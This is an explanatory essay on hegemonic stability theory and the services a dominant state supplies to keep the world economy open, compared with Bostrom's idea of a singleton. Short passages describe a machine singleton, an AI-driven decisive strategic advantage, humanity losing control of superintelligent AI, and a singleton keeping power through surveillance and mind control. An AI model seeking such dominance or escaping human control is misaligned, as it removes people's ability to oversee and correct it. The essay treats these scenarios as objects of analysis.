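# Hegemonic stability theory and the functions a dominant power must supply to keep order

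## What are a hegemon and a singleton, and why compare them?

Hegemonic stability theory in international relations holds that the world economy is most likely to stay open and stable when one state has far more power than any other. Scholars call such a state a hegemon, and their usual examples are Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States in the decades after 1945. A hegemon shapes the rules that states follow in dealing with each other, but it does not run their internal affairs. France, for example, kept its own government, army and taxes in both periods.

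The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the much newer term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to stop anyone from displacing it. The main difference is that a hegemon is the strongest of many sovereign states, while a singleton has no equal by definition. No singleton has ever existed on Earth, so predictions of how one would behave have to be based on something else. Hegemons are one of the few kinds of dominant agent with a long and well-studied record.

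### Order without a government

Scholars of international relations say that states live in anarchy, meaning that no authority above them can make them obey, not that there is chaos. In 1930, the United States raised its taxes on imports through the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act, and no world court or police force could strike the law down. *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (Krasner 1976) describes the wave of protective laws that followed in other countries. Britain raised its own tariffs in 1931 and gave up free trade altogether in 1932.

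Public goods are hard to pay for under anarchy because nobody can tax states the way a town taxes its residents to pay for street lights. A public good, such as street lighting, is one that nobody can shut others out of and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Among states, an end to a banking panic comes close. If one country lends enough to stop the panic from spreading, exporters everywhere keep their customers, including exporters in countries that lent nothing. Enjoying such a good while leaving its cost to others is called free riding.

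Suppose ten states of equal size would each gain 3 from a rescue fund that costs 10. Together they would gain 30, but a state that paid for the fund alone would lose 7, and each state does best if the other nine pay. If one of the ten were large enough to gain 12, it would have a reason to pay for the fund even if no other state did.

States build some order under anarchy through regimes, which are the rules, norms and procedures they follow in a particular field. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, under which governments negotiated tariff cuts in successive rounds after 1945, was the core of a trade regime. The Bretton Woods system was a monetary regime in which governments held their exchange rates steady against the dollar and the United States promised to exchange dollars for gold. Hegemonic stability theory is one explanation of why such regimes arise and last when no higher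 authority can enforce them.

### How the theory arose

The idea goes back to the economist Charles Kindleberger, who argued in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so wide, so deep and so long because the world economy lacked a leader. Britain, which had steadied it before the First World War, could no longer afford to do so, and the United States could but was unwilling. *A Really Big Question*, Benjamin Cohen's chapter on the history of the field, quotes Kindleberger's conclusion that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

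Cohen thinks Kindleberger drew this less from theory than from his own life. He had lived through the Depression, and in the late 1940s he worked at the State Department on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe. He was also indirectly involved in the West German currency reform of 1948. According to Meardon's *On Kindleberger and hegemony* (2014), Kindleberger returned to that reform in a 1990s essay, written with a fellow participant, to reclaim the theory from the scholars who had developed it after him.

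The timing helped the idea spread. In 1971 the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold, and the Bretton Woods system fell apart. The American share of world output fell from about a third in 1950 to less than a quarter in 1975. If the world economy had collapsed once because it lacked a leader, it seemed reasonable to fear that it might do so again.

Two political scientists took up the argument within three years. Robert Gilpin, in *U.S. Power and the Multinational Corporation* (1975), agreed that a liberal world economy needs a power to manage it, and added that the modern world economy had developed through a succession of dominant national economies, each resting on a political order. Krasner, who confined himself to trade, defined a hegemonic system as one with a single state much larger and relatively more advanced than its trading partners. He argued that trade is most likely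 to be open while such a state is rising.

How far ahead a state must be to count as a hegemon is a matter of judgement, and the two standard cases differ a good deal. By Krasner's figures, Britain around 1880 had 2.2 times the share of world trade of France, its nearest rival, and nearly twice France's share of foreign investment, but its economy was only about four fifths the size of the American one. In 1950, the US economy was more than three times the size of the next largest, the Soviet Union's. So "hegemon" covers both a state that dominated world commerce without having the largest economy and one that led on nearly every measure.

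Robert Keohane, another political scientist, later named the theory in a 1980 essay, "The Theory of Hegemonic Stability and Changes in International Economic Regimes, 1967–1977". He summarized it as the claim that strong regimes, with fairly precise rules that states mostly obey, develop best when one country dominates. He did not believe it himself, and later argued that regimes can outlive the power that built them. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, distinguished what makes states want a regime from how easily anyone can supply one, which is what a hegemon mostly affects.

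The founders differ in how strongly they make the claim. Kindleberger's line about one stabiliser sounds as if he thought a hegemon was strictly necessary. Krasner wrote only about what is likely, and he thought that a system of many small, highly developed states could be open too. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, deny that any of the founders thought openness impossible without a hegemon. They point out that Kindleberger cared about keeping an open system going through a crisis, not about creating one. But they also report that all three founders expected joint management by the United States, Western Europe and Japan to fall short, so the founders did think that one power could do something a group could not.

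The founders' forecast of closure did not come true, and trade kept growing faster than output. Webb and Krasner found that American power had weakened until about 1970 and then levelled off, so the decline that worried the founders had largely stopped by the time the founders published. Because the United States may have remained a hegemon, these findings do not refute the theory, but they make the post-war decades a poor test of what happens when a hegemon loses its dominance.

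### Who pays, and who gains more

Webb and Krasner divide the theory into two versions, which rest on different ideas of what keeps states from cooperating.

In Kindleberger's collective-goods version of the theory, every state gains from a stable and open economy, but small and medium-sized states hold back from contributing because they know their own contribution would hardly change the result. A world made up only of such states gets less stability than they all want. The hegemon solves this problem by contributing more than its share. On this account its leadership is fairly benign, and if anyone takes advantage, it is the free riders.

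Gilpin and Krasner accepted that reasoning but put more weight on security. In their version, states also care who gains more. Suppose a trade agreement would make one country 10 per cent richer and its neighbour 4 per cent richer. Both would gain, so in the collective-goods version the only obstacle is the cost of setting up the agreement. In the security version, the neighbour may refuse because the other country might use its larger gain to build a bigger army.

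A hegemon eases this problem because it is so far ahead that it can open its markets without risking its own safety. It can also get other states to open theirs. Krasner points out that foreign trade makes up a smaller part of a large economy than of a small one. If trade stops, the large state loses relatively little and its partners lose a lot, so it can threaten to close its market and they cannot credibly threaten the same. It can also offer access as a reward, or use force against much weaker places. Krasner notes that Britain forced India into the international economic system, which is hard to describe as paying for a public good.

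Most of the later debate followed the collective-goods version. Webb and Krasner thought this was a mistake, and their best evidence is the contrast in American policy during the Cold War. The United States kept trade and finance fairly open with Western Europe and Japan, even while those countries were catching up with it. But it restricted sales to the Soviet bloc that might strengthen a military rival, even though this cost American exporters money. Krasner was defending an approach he had helped to found, and the pattern comes from one country in one period, but the collective-goods version alone has trouble explaining it. A government that cared only about its total gains would have had little reason to treat the two groups so differently.

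### What a singleton is

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) borrows the word from mathematics, where a singleton is a set with only one member. He says the agency at the top of such a world order can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It can also effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

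The definition covers very different arrangements. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no central office, in which everyone holds the same basic values, or follows a moral code that rewards those who keep it, closely enough that the world acts as one agent. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within its reach. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that every party would rather avoid. A singleton can be good or bad, and Bostrom's chief worry is that if one goes bad, no outside society remains to overtake it, take in its refugees or set a better example.

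He also describes the case most relevant here, a machine singleton that might stay almost undetectable in daily life and only enforce certain background conditions, for example to guarantee security or to carry out "some other minimal governmental tasks". A singleton is minimal in this sense if it has authority over only a few functions, such as blocking threats that could end civilisation. It must still be as powerful as any other singleton to meet the definition. A hegemon leaves the internal affairs of other large states alone partly because taking them over would be difficult and dangerous, whereas a minimal singleton could take them over and would have to refrain.

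The question has become less abstract because some writers on artificial intelligence expect a single actor to pull far ahead of all others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its proponents reason that AI systems able to do AI research would turn a small lead into a growing one, and that the leader could then develop weapons that nobody else could defend against. This would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep that position. In this doctrine people stay in control of the AI, so the dominant agent would be a state that owns a very capable machine, whereas in Bostrom's example it is the machine itself. The paper also describes two competing views. In one, humanity loses control of superintelligent AI. In the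 other, AI takes over much human work but never lets one actor prevail over the others, so a singleton would not arise by this route.

### What there is to compare

One way to compare a hegemon with a singleton is by function, meaning the services a dominant power supplies to the system, such as lending in a crisis or enforcing a rule. Hegemons have supplied many of these, mostly to states that could have refused to cooperate. Some may be necessary in any world order, while others may have been needed only to win the consent of states too strong to coerce. A singleton with a narrow mandate would have to perform the necessary functions within that mandate, and might leave the rest to others. Evidence from the Cold War suggests that countries sharing a protector worried less about which of them gained more from trade, so a singleton that only guaranteed security might make other kinds of cooperation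 easier without organising them. But the same might not hold under a singleton, because its subjects, unlike those countries, could see no limits to their protector's power.

Hegemons and singletons may also differ in how long they last. Britain lost its position, and the American lead shrank after 1945 as other economies recovered, whereas Bostrom thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable. Part of this contrast comes from the definitions, because an agency that a rival could overthrow would not count as a singleton. Evidence can still bear on whether any real agent could become a singleton and remain one. A minimal singleton would have to preserve its limits as well as its position. Bostrom's case for permanence rests on surveillance, mind control and other security technologies that would let a singleton suppress internal challenges. These would protect its position but are hard to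 reconcile with a mandate to do very little.

Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would share the habits of large human bureaucracies, including their tendency to expand their own powers. This limits what the history of hegemons can show about a singleton. If a hegemon acted as it did because of its situation, for instance because protecting others is expensive, the lesson may carry over to a very different kind of agent, but it may not if the cause was domestic politics. For example, Krasner explains Britain's attachment to free trade after its lead had begun to shrink partly by the influence of the City of London, the country's financial centre. A machine need not contain such a lobby.

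## What must a dominant power supply to keep order?

Kindleberger drew up the first list of a dominant power's functions by asking what the world economy had lacked in 1929. His 1973 book named three, which *IR Folks from Times Past* (2012) quotes: "maintaining a relatively open market for distress goods", long-term lending that runs against the business cycle, and discounting in a crisis. Later lists are longer, but all build on these three.

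### Kindleberger's three functions

Distress goods are goods that producers must sell quickly at whatever price they can get. Suppose coffee growers borrowed money when coffee sold for 20 cents a pound, and it now sells for 10. They need to sell twice as much to make the same loan payments, and the extra coffee pushes the price down further. If a large country keeps its market open, the growers can at least sell their crop there. If it raises a tariff to protect its own farmers, the growers lose buyers when they most need them and may default.

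Countercyclical lending means lending more abroad when business at home is slack. Private lenders often do the opposite, because they avoid risk in a bad year. Their country also buys fewer imports in such a year, so foreigners can lose sales and loans at the same time. Suppose a small country earns 100 a year by exporting to a large one and borrows 20 from it. If a recession in the large country cuts those exports to 80, lending 40 instead of 20 would keep the small country's foreign money at 120. If the lending stopped, the small country would have only 80, a third less.

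Discounting a bill means buying it before it falls due, for slightly less than its face value. A merchant who will receive 100 in three months might sell that claim to a bank today for 98. In a panic, banks hold on to their cash and stop buying bills, so a merchant with good claims can go bankrupt while waiting for payment. A central bank that keeps buying acts as a lender of last resort. Kindleberger thought nobody did this on the necessary scale after 1929.

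### The longer lists

By 1981 Kindleberger had added two more functions, managing exchange rates to some degree and coordinating countries' monetary policies. In *The Political Economy of International Relations*, Gilpin (1987) quotes him as linking both to a world of flexible exchange rates and integrated capital markets. When money can cross borders freely, a rise in one country's interest rates draws in savings from abroad and pushes up its currency, so each central bank's decisions affect other countries. Both functions are less necessary where governments fix exchange rates and restrict capital movements. Kindleberger also relaxed his requirement that lending be countercyclical, asking only for a steady flow of capital.

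Gilpin's list is longer because he wants to explain how a liberal economy keeps going in ordinary years as well as in a slump. He accepts Kindleberger's functions and adds that the hegemon must make and enforce rules. It sets up regimes, stops states from cheating, and presses them to share the costs. It also prevents a state with a monopoly from exploiting its customers, and encourages countries to lower their trade barriers even if they would lose from free trade at first. Its own growth also helps, because it buys imports and sends capital and technology abroad. Gilpin counts international security as a public good, but calls it a more debatable case than open trade or a stable currency.

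In Gilpin's account, other states accept these rules partly because of the hegemon's prestige, which is mostly a reputation for power. That reputation lets a strong state get its way without having to fight. The rules cover borders as well as trade. Agreed borders serve much the same purpose among states as property rights do inside a country, since they settle who may use what.

Webb and Krasner group the functions a hegemon must perform under trade, money and development. Although they defend the security version of the theory, they do not list military protection among these functions. They treat security as a reason states accept or refuse openness, not as a service the hegemon supplies.

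| Function | Kindleberger, 1973 | Kindleberger, 1981 | Gilpin | Webb and Krasner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Open market for distress goods | Market for distress goods | Open, non-discriminatory trade | Leads trade liberalization; keeps its market open in recessions |
| Long-term capital | Countercyclical lending | Steady flow, if not countercyclical | Investment in developing economies | Investment capital for poorer regions |
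| Cash in a crisis | Discounting | Rediscounting when credit freezes | Lending of last resort | Liquidity, especially in crises |
| Currency and exchange rates | Not listed | Some management of exchange rates | Stable currency | International currency; management of exchange rates |
| Policy coordination | Not listed | Some coordination of monetary policies | Accepts Kindleberger's addition | Not listed |
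| Rules | Part of his definition of leadership | Not listed | Creates regimes and stops cheating | Sets and enforces economic rules |
| Security | Not listed | Not listed | Listed, but as debatable | Not listed |

### What a hegemon must possess

Keohane listed the resources a hegemon must have, rather than the functions it must supply: control over raw materials, sources of capital and markets, along with a competitive advantage in producing highly valued goods. A fuller version of his wording, quoted by E-International Relations, specifies a large market for imports, which is the resource people most easily confuse with a function. The United States had a very large market when it passed the Smoot-Hawley tariff in 1930, but it did not supply the function of keeping that market open to imports. Kindleberger's complaint that the United States could have led but would not makes sense only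 if having the resources is separate from supplying the functions.

A hegemon can also use its resources for its own benefit. Gilpin gives the example of seigniorage, the profit from issuing a currency that foreigners want. If a government prints a banknote for a few cents and a foreigner accepts it for 100 dollars' worth of goods, the issuing country gains nearly 100 dollars for as long as the note stays abroad. Britain and the United States both used this advantage.

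Adding up resources can also give the wrong idea of what a hegemon can do. By Webb and Krasner's figures, the American share of the world's monetary reserves, the gold and foreign currency that governments keep for international payments, fell from about 50 per cent in 1950 to 15.5 per cent in 1970. So large a fall would have seriously constrained most countries, but it mattered much less to the United States, which could pay foreigners in dollars it created itself.

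### Leadership and dominance

A country dominates others when they have to adjust to what it does and it can largely ignore what they do. Kindleberger thought that a stable economy needed more than dominance, and Gilpin notes that Kindleberger preferred the words "leadership" and "responsibility" to "hegemony". Hamada (1995) says in *A Simple Analytic of a Selfish Hegemon* that Kindleberger disliked the overtones of force, threat and pressure in "hegemony", and compared a leading country to the father of a family. *A Really Big Question* quotes a definition of leadership in which the leading country sets standards of conduct, tries to get others to follow them, and agrees "to take on an undue share of the burdens of the system".

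Britain before 1914 is a standard example of such a leader, but the way the gold standard worked fits the description badly. Countries on the gold standard promised to exchange their money for fixed amounts of gold. When the Bank of England raised its lending rate, money flowed into London from abroad. According to Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, the main centres on the Continent then raised their own rates, which drew money from countries outside Europe or reduced the usual flow of capital to them. Those countries had thin financial markets and could not pull the money back, so they bore most of the danger of running out of gold. Britain was dominant, but it passed to other countries a burden that a leader in Kindleberger's sense would have taken on. Eichengreen concludes that the system rested less on British hegemony than on a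 collective hegemony of the European centre over everyone else.

Hamada also doubts that leadership requires generous motives. He thinks the United States was selfish even at the height of its power, but that its interests then happened to roughly match the world's. If he is right, a leader and a merely dominant country may want the same things, and the way to tell them apart is by who bears the costs when something goes wrong. The gold standard example suggests that a country can also be a leader in trade but merely dominant in money, since Britain kept its market open throughout this period.

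### How to tell functions apart

The table's seven rows may not correspond to seven separate functions, because two names may refer to the same service, or one name may cover several. Hamada warns that it is misleading to put very different situations under a single label such as "public goods", because the states in them face different incentives. Small countries can free ride on a large one when the good is truly public, but with tariffs the large country may take advantage of the small ones, because it buys so much that it can push down the prices of what they sell.

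One test of whether two functions are separate is whether they supply different goods. The end of a panic is close to a public good. An open market is less clearly one, because a government can let in one country's wheat and keep out another's. Gowa (2011), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, reports that critics attacked the theory on this point, among others, though she thinks they overstated their case. A long-term loan goes to a particular borrower, and others benefit only indirectly, for example when the borrower can keep buying their exports. By this test, Kindleberger's three functions are separate, but his "discounting" is the same function as the crisis liquidity in Webb and Krasner's summary.

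Functions can also be told apart by what goes wrong when each is missing. By this test, "managing the monetary system" covers at least two functions. Eichengreen divides the work into adjustment, which is how countries correct lasting deficits and surpluses in their foreign payments, and liquidity, which is whether there are enough reserves for all countries. If adjustment fails, a country keeps losing reserves until it has to devalue its currency or restrict payments. If liquidity fails, many countries compete for too little gold or foreign currency, and prices fall everywhere. Under the gold standard, London played a large part in adjustment, but most new liquidity came from gold mines, over which British dominance had little influence.

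This second test is hard to apply to the period that inspired the theory. In the early 1930s, tariffs rose, foreign lending dried up and banks failed, and each problem made the others worse. The Depression therefore cannot show how much damage any single missing function did. It may not even show that a missing hegemon was to blame. Eichengreen points out that by the 1920s central banks were paying more attention to conditions at home, especially unemployment, and were less willing to set policy for the sake of the exchange rate. Before 1914 they had mostly agreed on what monetary policy was for. In his view, Britain's part in policy coordination was to be a focal point, an obvious choice that others settle on because they expect everyone else to do the same. A focal point is of little use to governments that no longer want to coordinate. Gilpin himself admits that two hegemonic systems are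 too few to prove or disprove the theory.

The negotiations that led to the Bretton Woods agreement of 1944 suggest that different countries can supply the two functions, making the rules and providing the money. John Maynard Keynes, for Britain, proposed an international fund of 26 billion dollars, which could have obliged the United States to finance up to 23 billion of its own exports. Harry Dexter White, for the United States, proposed 5 billion, with an American contribution of 2 billion. The final agreement provided for 8.8 billion and limited the American obligation to 2.75 billion, so the United States largely decided the fund's size. It had also wanted the fund to be able to veto any change in a country's exchange rate, but it gave way. The agreement let countries devalue to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term it did not define. Britain also won the right to keep its controls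 on movements of capital. Eichengreen finds it curious, if the theory is right, that a war-damaged country dependent on American loans and goods could win so many concessions.

Political bargains sometimes tie together functions that different actors could supply. In the 1960s President Charles de Gaulle of France tried to drive American companies out of the European Common Market but failed because West Germany would not support him. Gilpin saw an unspoken exchange behind West Germany's refusal, in which the United States defended West Germany and West Germany protected American investment. Foreign investment does not inherently require the investor's government to station troops in the host country, but if Gilpin is right, American companies might have lost their place in Europe without the security guarantee.

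### When one function needs another

Crisis lending provides cash during a panic. A country's ability to do it depends heavily on who issues the international currency, the common money that traders use every day.

Suppose banks outside the United States must repay 100 billion dollars this week and hold sound loans worth 120 billion that will be repaid next year. They have enough assets but cannot turn them into dollars in time. The Federal Reserve can create 100 billion dollars, lend it to the banks with the loans as security, and collect the money next year.

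Now suppose another country's central bank takes on the job with 30 billion dollars in reserve. It can create as much of its own money as it likes, but the banks' creditors want dollars. It could sell its own money to buy dollars, but heavy selling would make each further dollar more expensive. Once it has lent its 30 billion, it is close to its limit. Creditors who expect this have a reason to demand payment before the dollars run out, so an inadequate rescue might speed up the panic. In 1989, Webb and Krasner called the United States the only country able to create money that foreigners were willing to hold, which would have made it very hard for any other country to take over this function.

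Foreigners' use of a currency in turn depends on its issuer's willingness to help them in a panic. Companies and banks are more willing to borrow in a currency if they expect to be able to get it in an emergency. An issuer that always refused to help would give them a reason to use another currency.

Crisis lending and issuing the currency supply different goods and fail in different ways, but either one actor must do both or the crisis lender needs an arrangement with the issuer. That actor need not be a dominant state. Under Keynes's plan, an international clearing union would have issued its own money, called bancor, and countries short of funds could have drawn on it at their own discretion. The union would have combined lending and currency without giving any one country control of either. The plan was not adopted, largely because it would have put so much of the cost on the United States,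 so it shows only that the arrangement was conceivable.

### Which functions recur

Market access, long-term capital and cash in a crisis appear on all the lists of functions. The lists are not independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence. Gilpin takes these functions partly from Kindleberger, and Webb and Krasner summarize both of them. Rule-setting also appears on all the lists, if Kindleberger's definition of leadership counts as part of his.

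Even the functions that appear on every list may not be necessary in every order. Gilpin limits the theory to liberal economies and says that other kinds of international economy have existed without a hegemon. He gives the Soviet bloc as an example of hegemony without a commitment to free markets. Where governments plan most trade and own the banks, there is much less need for a market for distress goods or a lender of last resort. Managing exchange rates applies even more narrowly, since Kindleberger added it for a world of floating rates and free capital movement.

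Rules and security are much less tied to one economic system. The Persian Empire imposed trade rules on its smaller neighbours and mediated their disputes more than two thousand years before the idea of discounting in a crisis existed. Security, however, appears on only one of the lists, and with a caveat.

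## Why would one power pay for an order that everyone enjoys?

The usual answer comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that most members of a large group gain too little from a shared good to pay for it, but a very large member may gain enough. The collective-goods version of hegemonic stability theory is based on this reasoning.

### Olson's privileged group

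Suppose a rescue fund costs 100 and brings benefits of 300, which states share in proportion to their size. A state that receives half the benefit gains 150, so it can pay the whole cost and come out 50 ahead. Olson called a group with such a member privileged. Ten equal states would gain only 30 each, so none of them would pay.

In the privileged group, the leader nets 50, while the other states pay nothing and net 150 between them. The leader could threaten to close the fund unless the others contribute, but they know that closing it would cost the leader 50. Its large stake gives it a reason to pay but also weakens its bargaining position. Olson and Richard Zeckhauser later used similar reasoning to explain why the largest member of a military alliance tends to pay more than its share of the cost. Keohane notes that a large state also has more reason than a small one to organise a joint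 effort. It may therefore try to recruit contributors before paying for everything itself.

A state's stake in a good can be far out of proportion to its size. In 1922, governments met in Genoa to discuss how to rebuild the monetary system after the First World War. Britain was the weaker of the two leading financial powers, but it depended heavily on trade and pushed hard for a common system. The United States had the larger economy but did not send an official delegation. Eichengreen explains that American prosperity depended less on rapid trade growth, and that American officials feared they would have to make one-sided concessions on war debts. This is consistent with Olson's argument if the American share of the benefit was smaller than the American share of world output. In that case, however, we cannot predict from a state's size alone whether it will contribute.

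### Can two states replace one?

If the leader's share of the benefit falls to 30 per cent and the second-largest state receives 20 per cent, the leader gains 90 from the fund and the second state gains 60, so neither will pay 100 alone. Together they gain 150. If the leader pays 60 and the second state pays 40, they net 30 and 20, and both are better off than with no fund.

The best-known theoretical attack on hegemonic stability theory centres on the possibility of such small groups. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, argued that the theory must assume that the goods at stake are public and that states cannot act collectively. He thought the first assumption narrowed the theory's range and the second was probably false even within it. Using simple formal models, he showed that a hegemon's decline can lead to a better total outcome and a better distribution than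 at the peak of its power.

The rescue fund shows how the distribution can change. When the leader received half of the benefit, nobody believed that it would let the fund close. With only 30 per cent, it would be better off without the fund than paying for it alone, so its refusal to do so is believable. The second state must now contribute at least 10 or go without the fund.

The total benefit to all states, minus costs, can rise too. Suppose that spending another 100 would enlarge the fund and add 150 to its benefits. A leader that receives half of the benefits would gain only 75, so it keeps the fund small. Ten small states receive the other half, 5 per cent each. Four of them then form a union, which also takes ten percentage points from the leader. The leader now has 40 per cent and the union 30, so they would gain 60 and 45 from the larger fund. Together that is 105, just enough to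 cover the cost of enlarging it. The total for all states, minus costs, then rises from 200 to 250.

In this example the improvement depends on the rise of a second large state, so it matters a lot which states grow when a hegemon declines. If the leader's ten points had instead been split equally among the ten small states, the leader would have gained only 60 from the larger fund, and no state would have been big enough to make up the difference easily.

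Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, thought that Snidal had defended his conclusion badly, but they reached it with a different model, in which the hegemon may gain from its own decline. Suppose the order costs 100 and yields a total benefit of 300. A leader that receives half of the benefit nets 50 by paying alone. If its share falls to 30 per cent and the second state's is 25 per cent, the second state would be willing to pay up to 75. If it paid the full 75, the leader would pay 25 for a benefit of 90 and net 65, though the leader would have to bargain very well to get that much.

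Bargaining is the weak point of all these arrangements. If a third state received 20 per cent of the benefit, alongside the leader with 30 and the second state with 20, any two of the three would gain enough to pay for the fund, and each would prefer that the other two did. Hausken and Plümper (1996), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, found this kind of conflict in a model where each country can act as a hegemon, join a group of leaders, or follow and pay nothing. Several sets of leaders can be stable, because no member gains by leaving once the others are paying, but the countries disagree about which set should lead. In the rescue fund example, it is also stable for nobody to pay, since a state that paid alone would lose money.

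Olson accepted that a leader whom others trust or fear might work out a bargain, partly by guessing who is bluffing, but he doubted that this could produce enough of the collective good in a large group. His doubt applies less to Snidal's argument, which concerns two or three states, though those states must still agree on how much each will contribute.

*Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008) models a game in which the largest state repeatedly chooses how much effort to demand from the members of a coalition. High demands get more from each member but drive some states away. States that stay weigh the savings from free riding now against the loss of cooperation later. The model implies that a very strong hegemon tends to gather a few states that each contribute a lot, and that as it weakens, more states generally take part but each contributes less.

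That result depends partly on a modelling choice. Repeated games of this kind have infinitely many equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that nobody has a reason to abandon. Stone and colleagues studied those in which all contributors make the same effort. They defend the choice as realistic, but it excludes coalitions in which the strongest member makes most of the effort, as in Kindleberger's account.

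### Would a hegemon punish a defector?

A hegemon could also maintain an order by making other states follow its rules. Eichengreen compares it to the dominant firm in a cartel, a group of companies that agree to keep prices high. The firm can pay smaller members to comply (the "carrot") or threaten them with retaliation (the "stick"). He then uses a simple game to examine whether a large country would use the stick.

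Two countries have fixed the value of their currencies in gold. If one devalues, its exports become cheaper abroad and it takes some output away from the other. The small country produces a share s of world output Q, and the large one produces the rest, 1 − s. A devaluation of size Δe moves output worth aΔe from one country to the other, where a measures how strongly output responds. It also damages monetary stability, which costs the world c, and the two countries bear this cost in proportion to their size.

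The small country moves first. If it devalues, the large country can accept the loss or devalue by the same amount. Retaliating recovers the lost output but damages monetary stability again by the same amount. The last two columns below use Q = 400, s = 1/4, aΔe = 10 and c = 16.

| Outcome | Small country | Large country | Small, in numbers | Large, in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither devalues | sQ | (1 − s)Q | 100 | 300 |
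| Only the small country devalues | sQ + aΔe − sc | (1 − s)Q − aΔe − (1 − s)c | 106 | 278 |
| Both devalue | sQ − 2sc | (1 − s)Q − 2(1 − s)c | 92 | 276 |

The small country gains 6 by devaluing if the large one does nothing. It would lose 8 if the large one retaliated, but retaliation would leave the large country with 276 instead of 278, because it would win back 10 in output and suffer another 12 in monetary damage. The small country can predict that the large one won't retaliate, so it devalues.

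Two equal countries do better. Each starts with 200. If one devalues and the other does nothing, the first ends up with 202 and the second with 182. If the second retaliates, both end up with 184, so it is better off retaliating. Each country knows that the other would retaliate, so neither devalues.

In the exchange-rate model that Eichengreen examines, the large country is unlikely to break the rules itself, because it would bear most of the damage. For the same reason, it is also a poor enforcer, which is close to the opposite of what hegemonic stability theory predicts. Eichengreen concludes that the model supports the theory only in a weak sense. Gilpin's claim that a hegemon stops other states from cheating needs further argument, at least for exchange rates.

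Even the weak sense has a prominent exception, because the United States broke the rules of Bretton Woods in 1971, while it still had the world's largest economy. The model fits that system only loosely, since both countries in the model fix their currencies to gold, whereas most members of Bretton Woods fixed theirs to the dollar. But it does suggest why a hegemon's own defection can be so disruptive. In another version of the model, a devaluation by a large country is more likely to push a small one off the common standard than the reverse.

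The result changes if the large country can pay the small one not to devalue. In the example, the small country gains 6 from devaluing and the large one loses 22, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off. Eichengreen finds that the more dominant a country is, the more likely it is to prefer paying to punishing. The hegemon therefore stabilises the order again, but by buying compliance. Payments might also weaken deterrence between equals, because a country that expects a payment instead of retaliation has more reason to threaten to devalue.

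A reputation for punishing defectors could make the threat of punishment more effective. Punishing the small country leaves the large one only 2 worse off than tolerating its devaluation, and preventing a similar devaluation next year would spare it a loss of 22. A large country might therefore punish early defectors to discourage later ones. This can only work if other countries are unsure what it will do, since a country that knew all the payoffs in a single round would see that punishing leaves the large country worse off. Eichengreen cites work by James Alt and others arguing that large countries can build such a reputation most efficiently.

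He also points out that small countries often depend more on foreign trade, so monetary disorder may hurt them more than their size suggests. If the damage to the small country from its own devaluation were 11 instead of 4, it would lose by devaluing even without punishment. How often this happens is an empirical question.

### Is open trade a public good?

In 1984, the political scientist John Conybeare objected that Olson's argument fits open trade poorly if governments can shut particular countries out of their markets. As Hausken and Plümper explain, he also thought that countries compete for the benefits of open markets, so one country's gain can leave less for others.

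Conybeare also raised an objection about the hegemon's motives. A very large country can profit from restricting trade. Suppose a country that grows no wheat imports 100 million sacks at 10 dollars each and sets a tariff of 2 dollars per sack. Because it is such an important customer, foreign sellers cut their price to 9 dollars. Its buyers now pay 11 dollars and buy 90 million sacks. The government collects 180 million dollars, while the buyers lose about 95 million, so the country as a whole gains 85 million at the expense of foreign farmers.

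A small country could not do this, because the world price would stay at 10 dollars and its own buyers would pay the whole tariff. The tariff that brings a country the largest gain is called its optimal tariff, and it is zero for a country too small to affect world prices. By this reasoning, a hegemon has more to gain from protection than any other country, which makes it an unlikely defender of free trade.

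Other countries can retaliate with tariffs of their own, but Gowa, answering the critics in 1989, notes that retaliation may not protect them. A state with much more market power than the rest can end a tariff war better off than it was under free trade.

Gowa replied to Conybeare that a hegemon could earn more over time by not using its full market power. A firm that dominates a market sometimes keeps its price low to deter rivals from entering, which economists call limit pricing. Similarly, a hegemon that used its market power to the full might encourage other countries to build their own industries. Conybeare had considered and rejected a similar argument, saying that it amounted to claiming that "the hegemon is not really a hegemon". Gowa found this unpersuasive because even a dominant country may eventually face new competitors.

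A review essay, *The foreign policy of a declining power* (1991), accepts that limit pricing would discourage a hegemon from taxing its exports, but not that it would lead the hegemon to open its own market. A hegemon that wanted to slow the growth of foreign industry would do better to admit food and raw materials freely while keeping high tariffs on manufactured goods. Britain let in foreign manufactures too, so limit pricing can explain only part of its policy.

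Gowa also doubted that a small group could easily take the hegemon's place. Punishing a state that abandons free trade is a burden that each member would rather leave to the others. The members might also disagree about which of several possible arrangements to enforce. *The foreign policy of a declining power* argues in response that trade treaties between pairs of countries avoid both problems. If France breaks a treaty with Germany, Germany can raise its tariff on French goods without waiting for anyone else. The essay argues that a network of such treaties worked in Europe before 1914.

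These treaties also show that governments can exclude others from trade, but doing so takes effort. Hausken and Plümper argue that open trade is neither a purely public nor a purely private good, because governments have to monitor each other and take political decisions to shut someone out. Without that effort, outsiders benefit from an open economy much as they would from a public good.

Stone and colleagues' model includes a cost of excluding others from a good's benefits, which can be low for some goods and prohibitive for others. Cuts in carbon dioxide emissions are an extreme case, since there is no feasible way to keep their benefits from a country that goes on polluting. Trade lies in between. They draw on the political scientist Kenneth Oye, who argued that the postwar trade system was designed to be a public good. Its most-favoured-nation rule required a member that offered a tariff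 cut to one member to extend it to all the others. Small countries could therefore stay out of the bargaining and still benefit. The large ones accepted this because separate deals would have been so much work. Ten countries need 45 treaties to cover every pair, and a hundred need 4,950.

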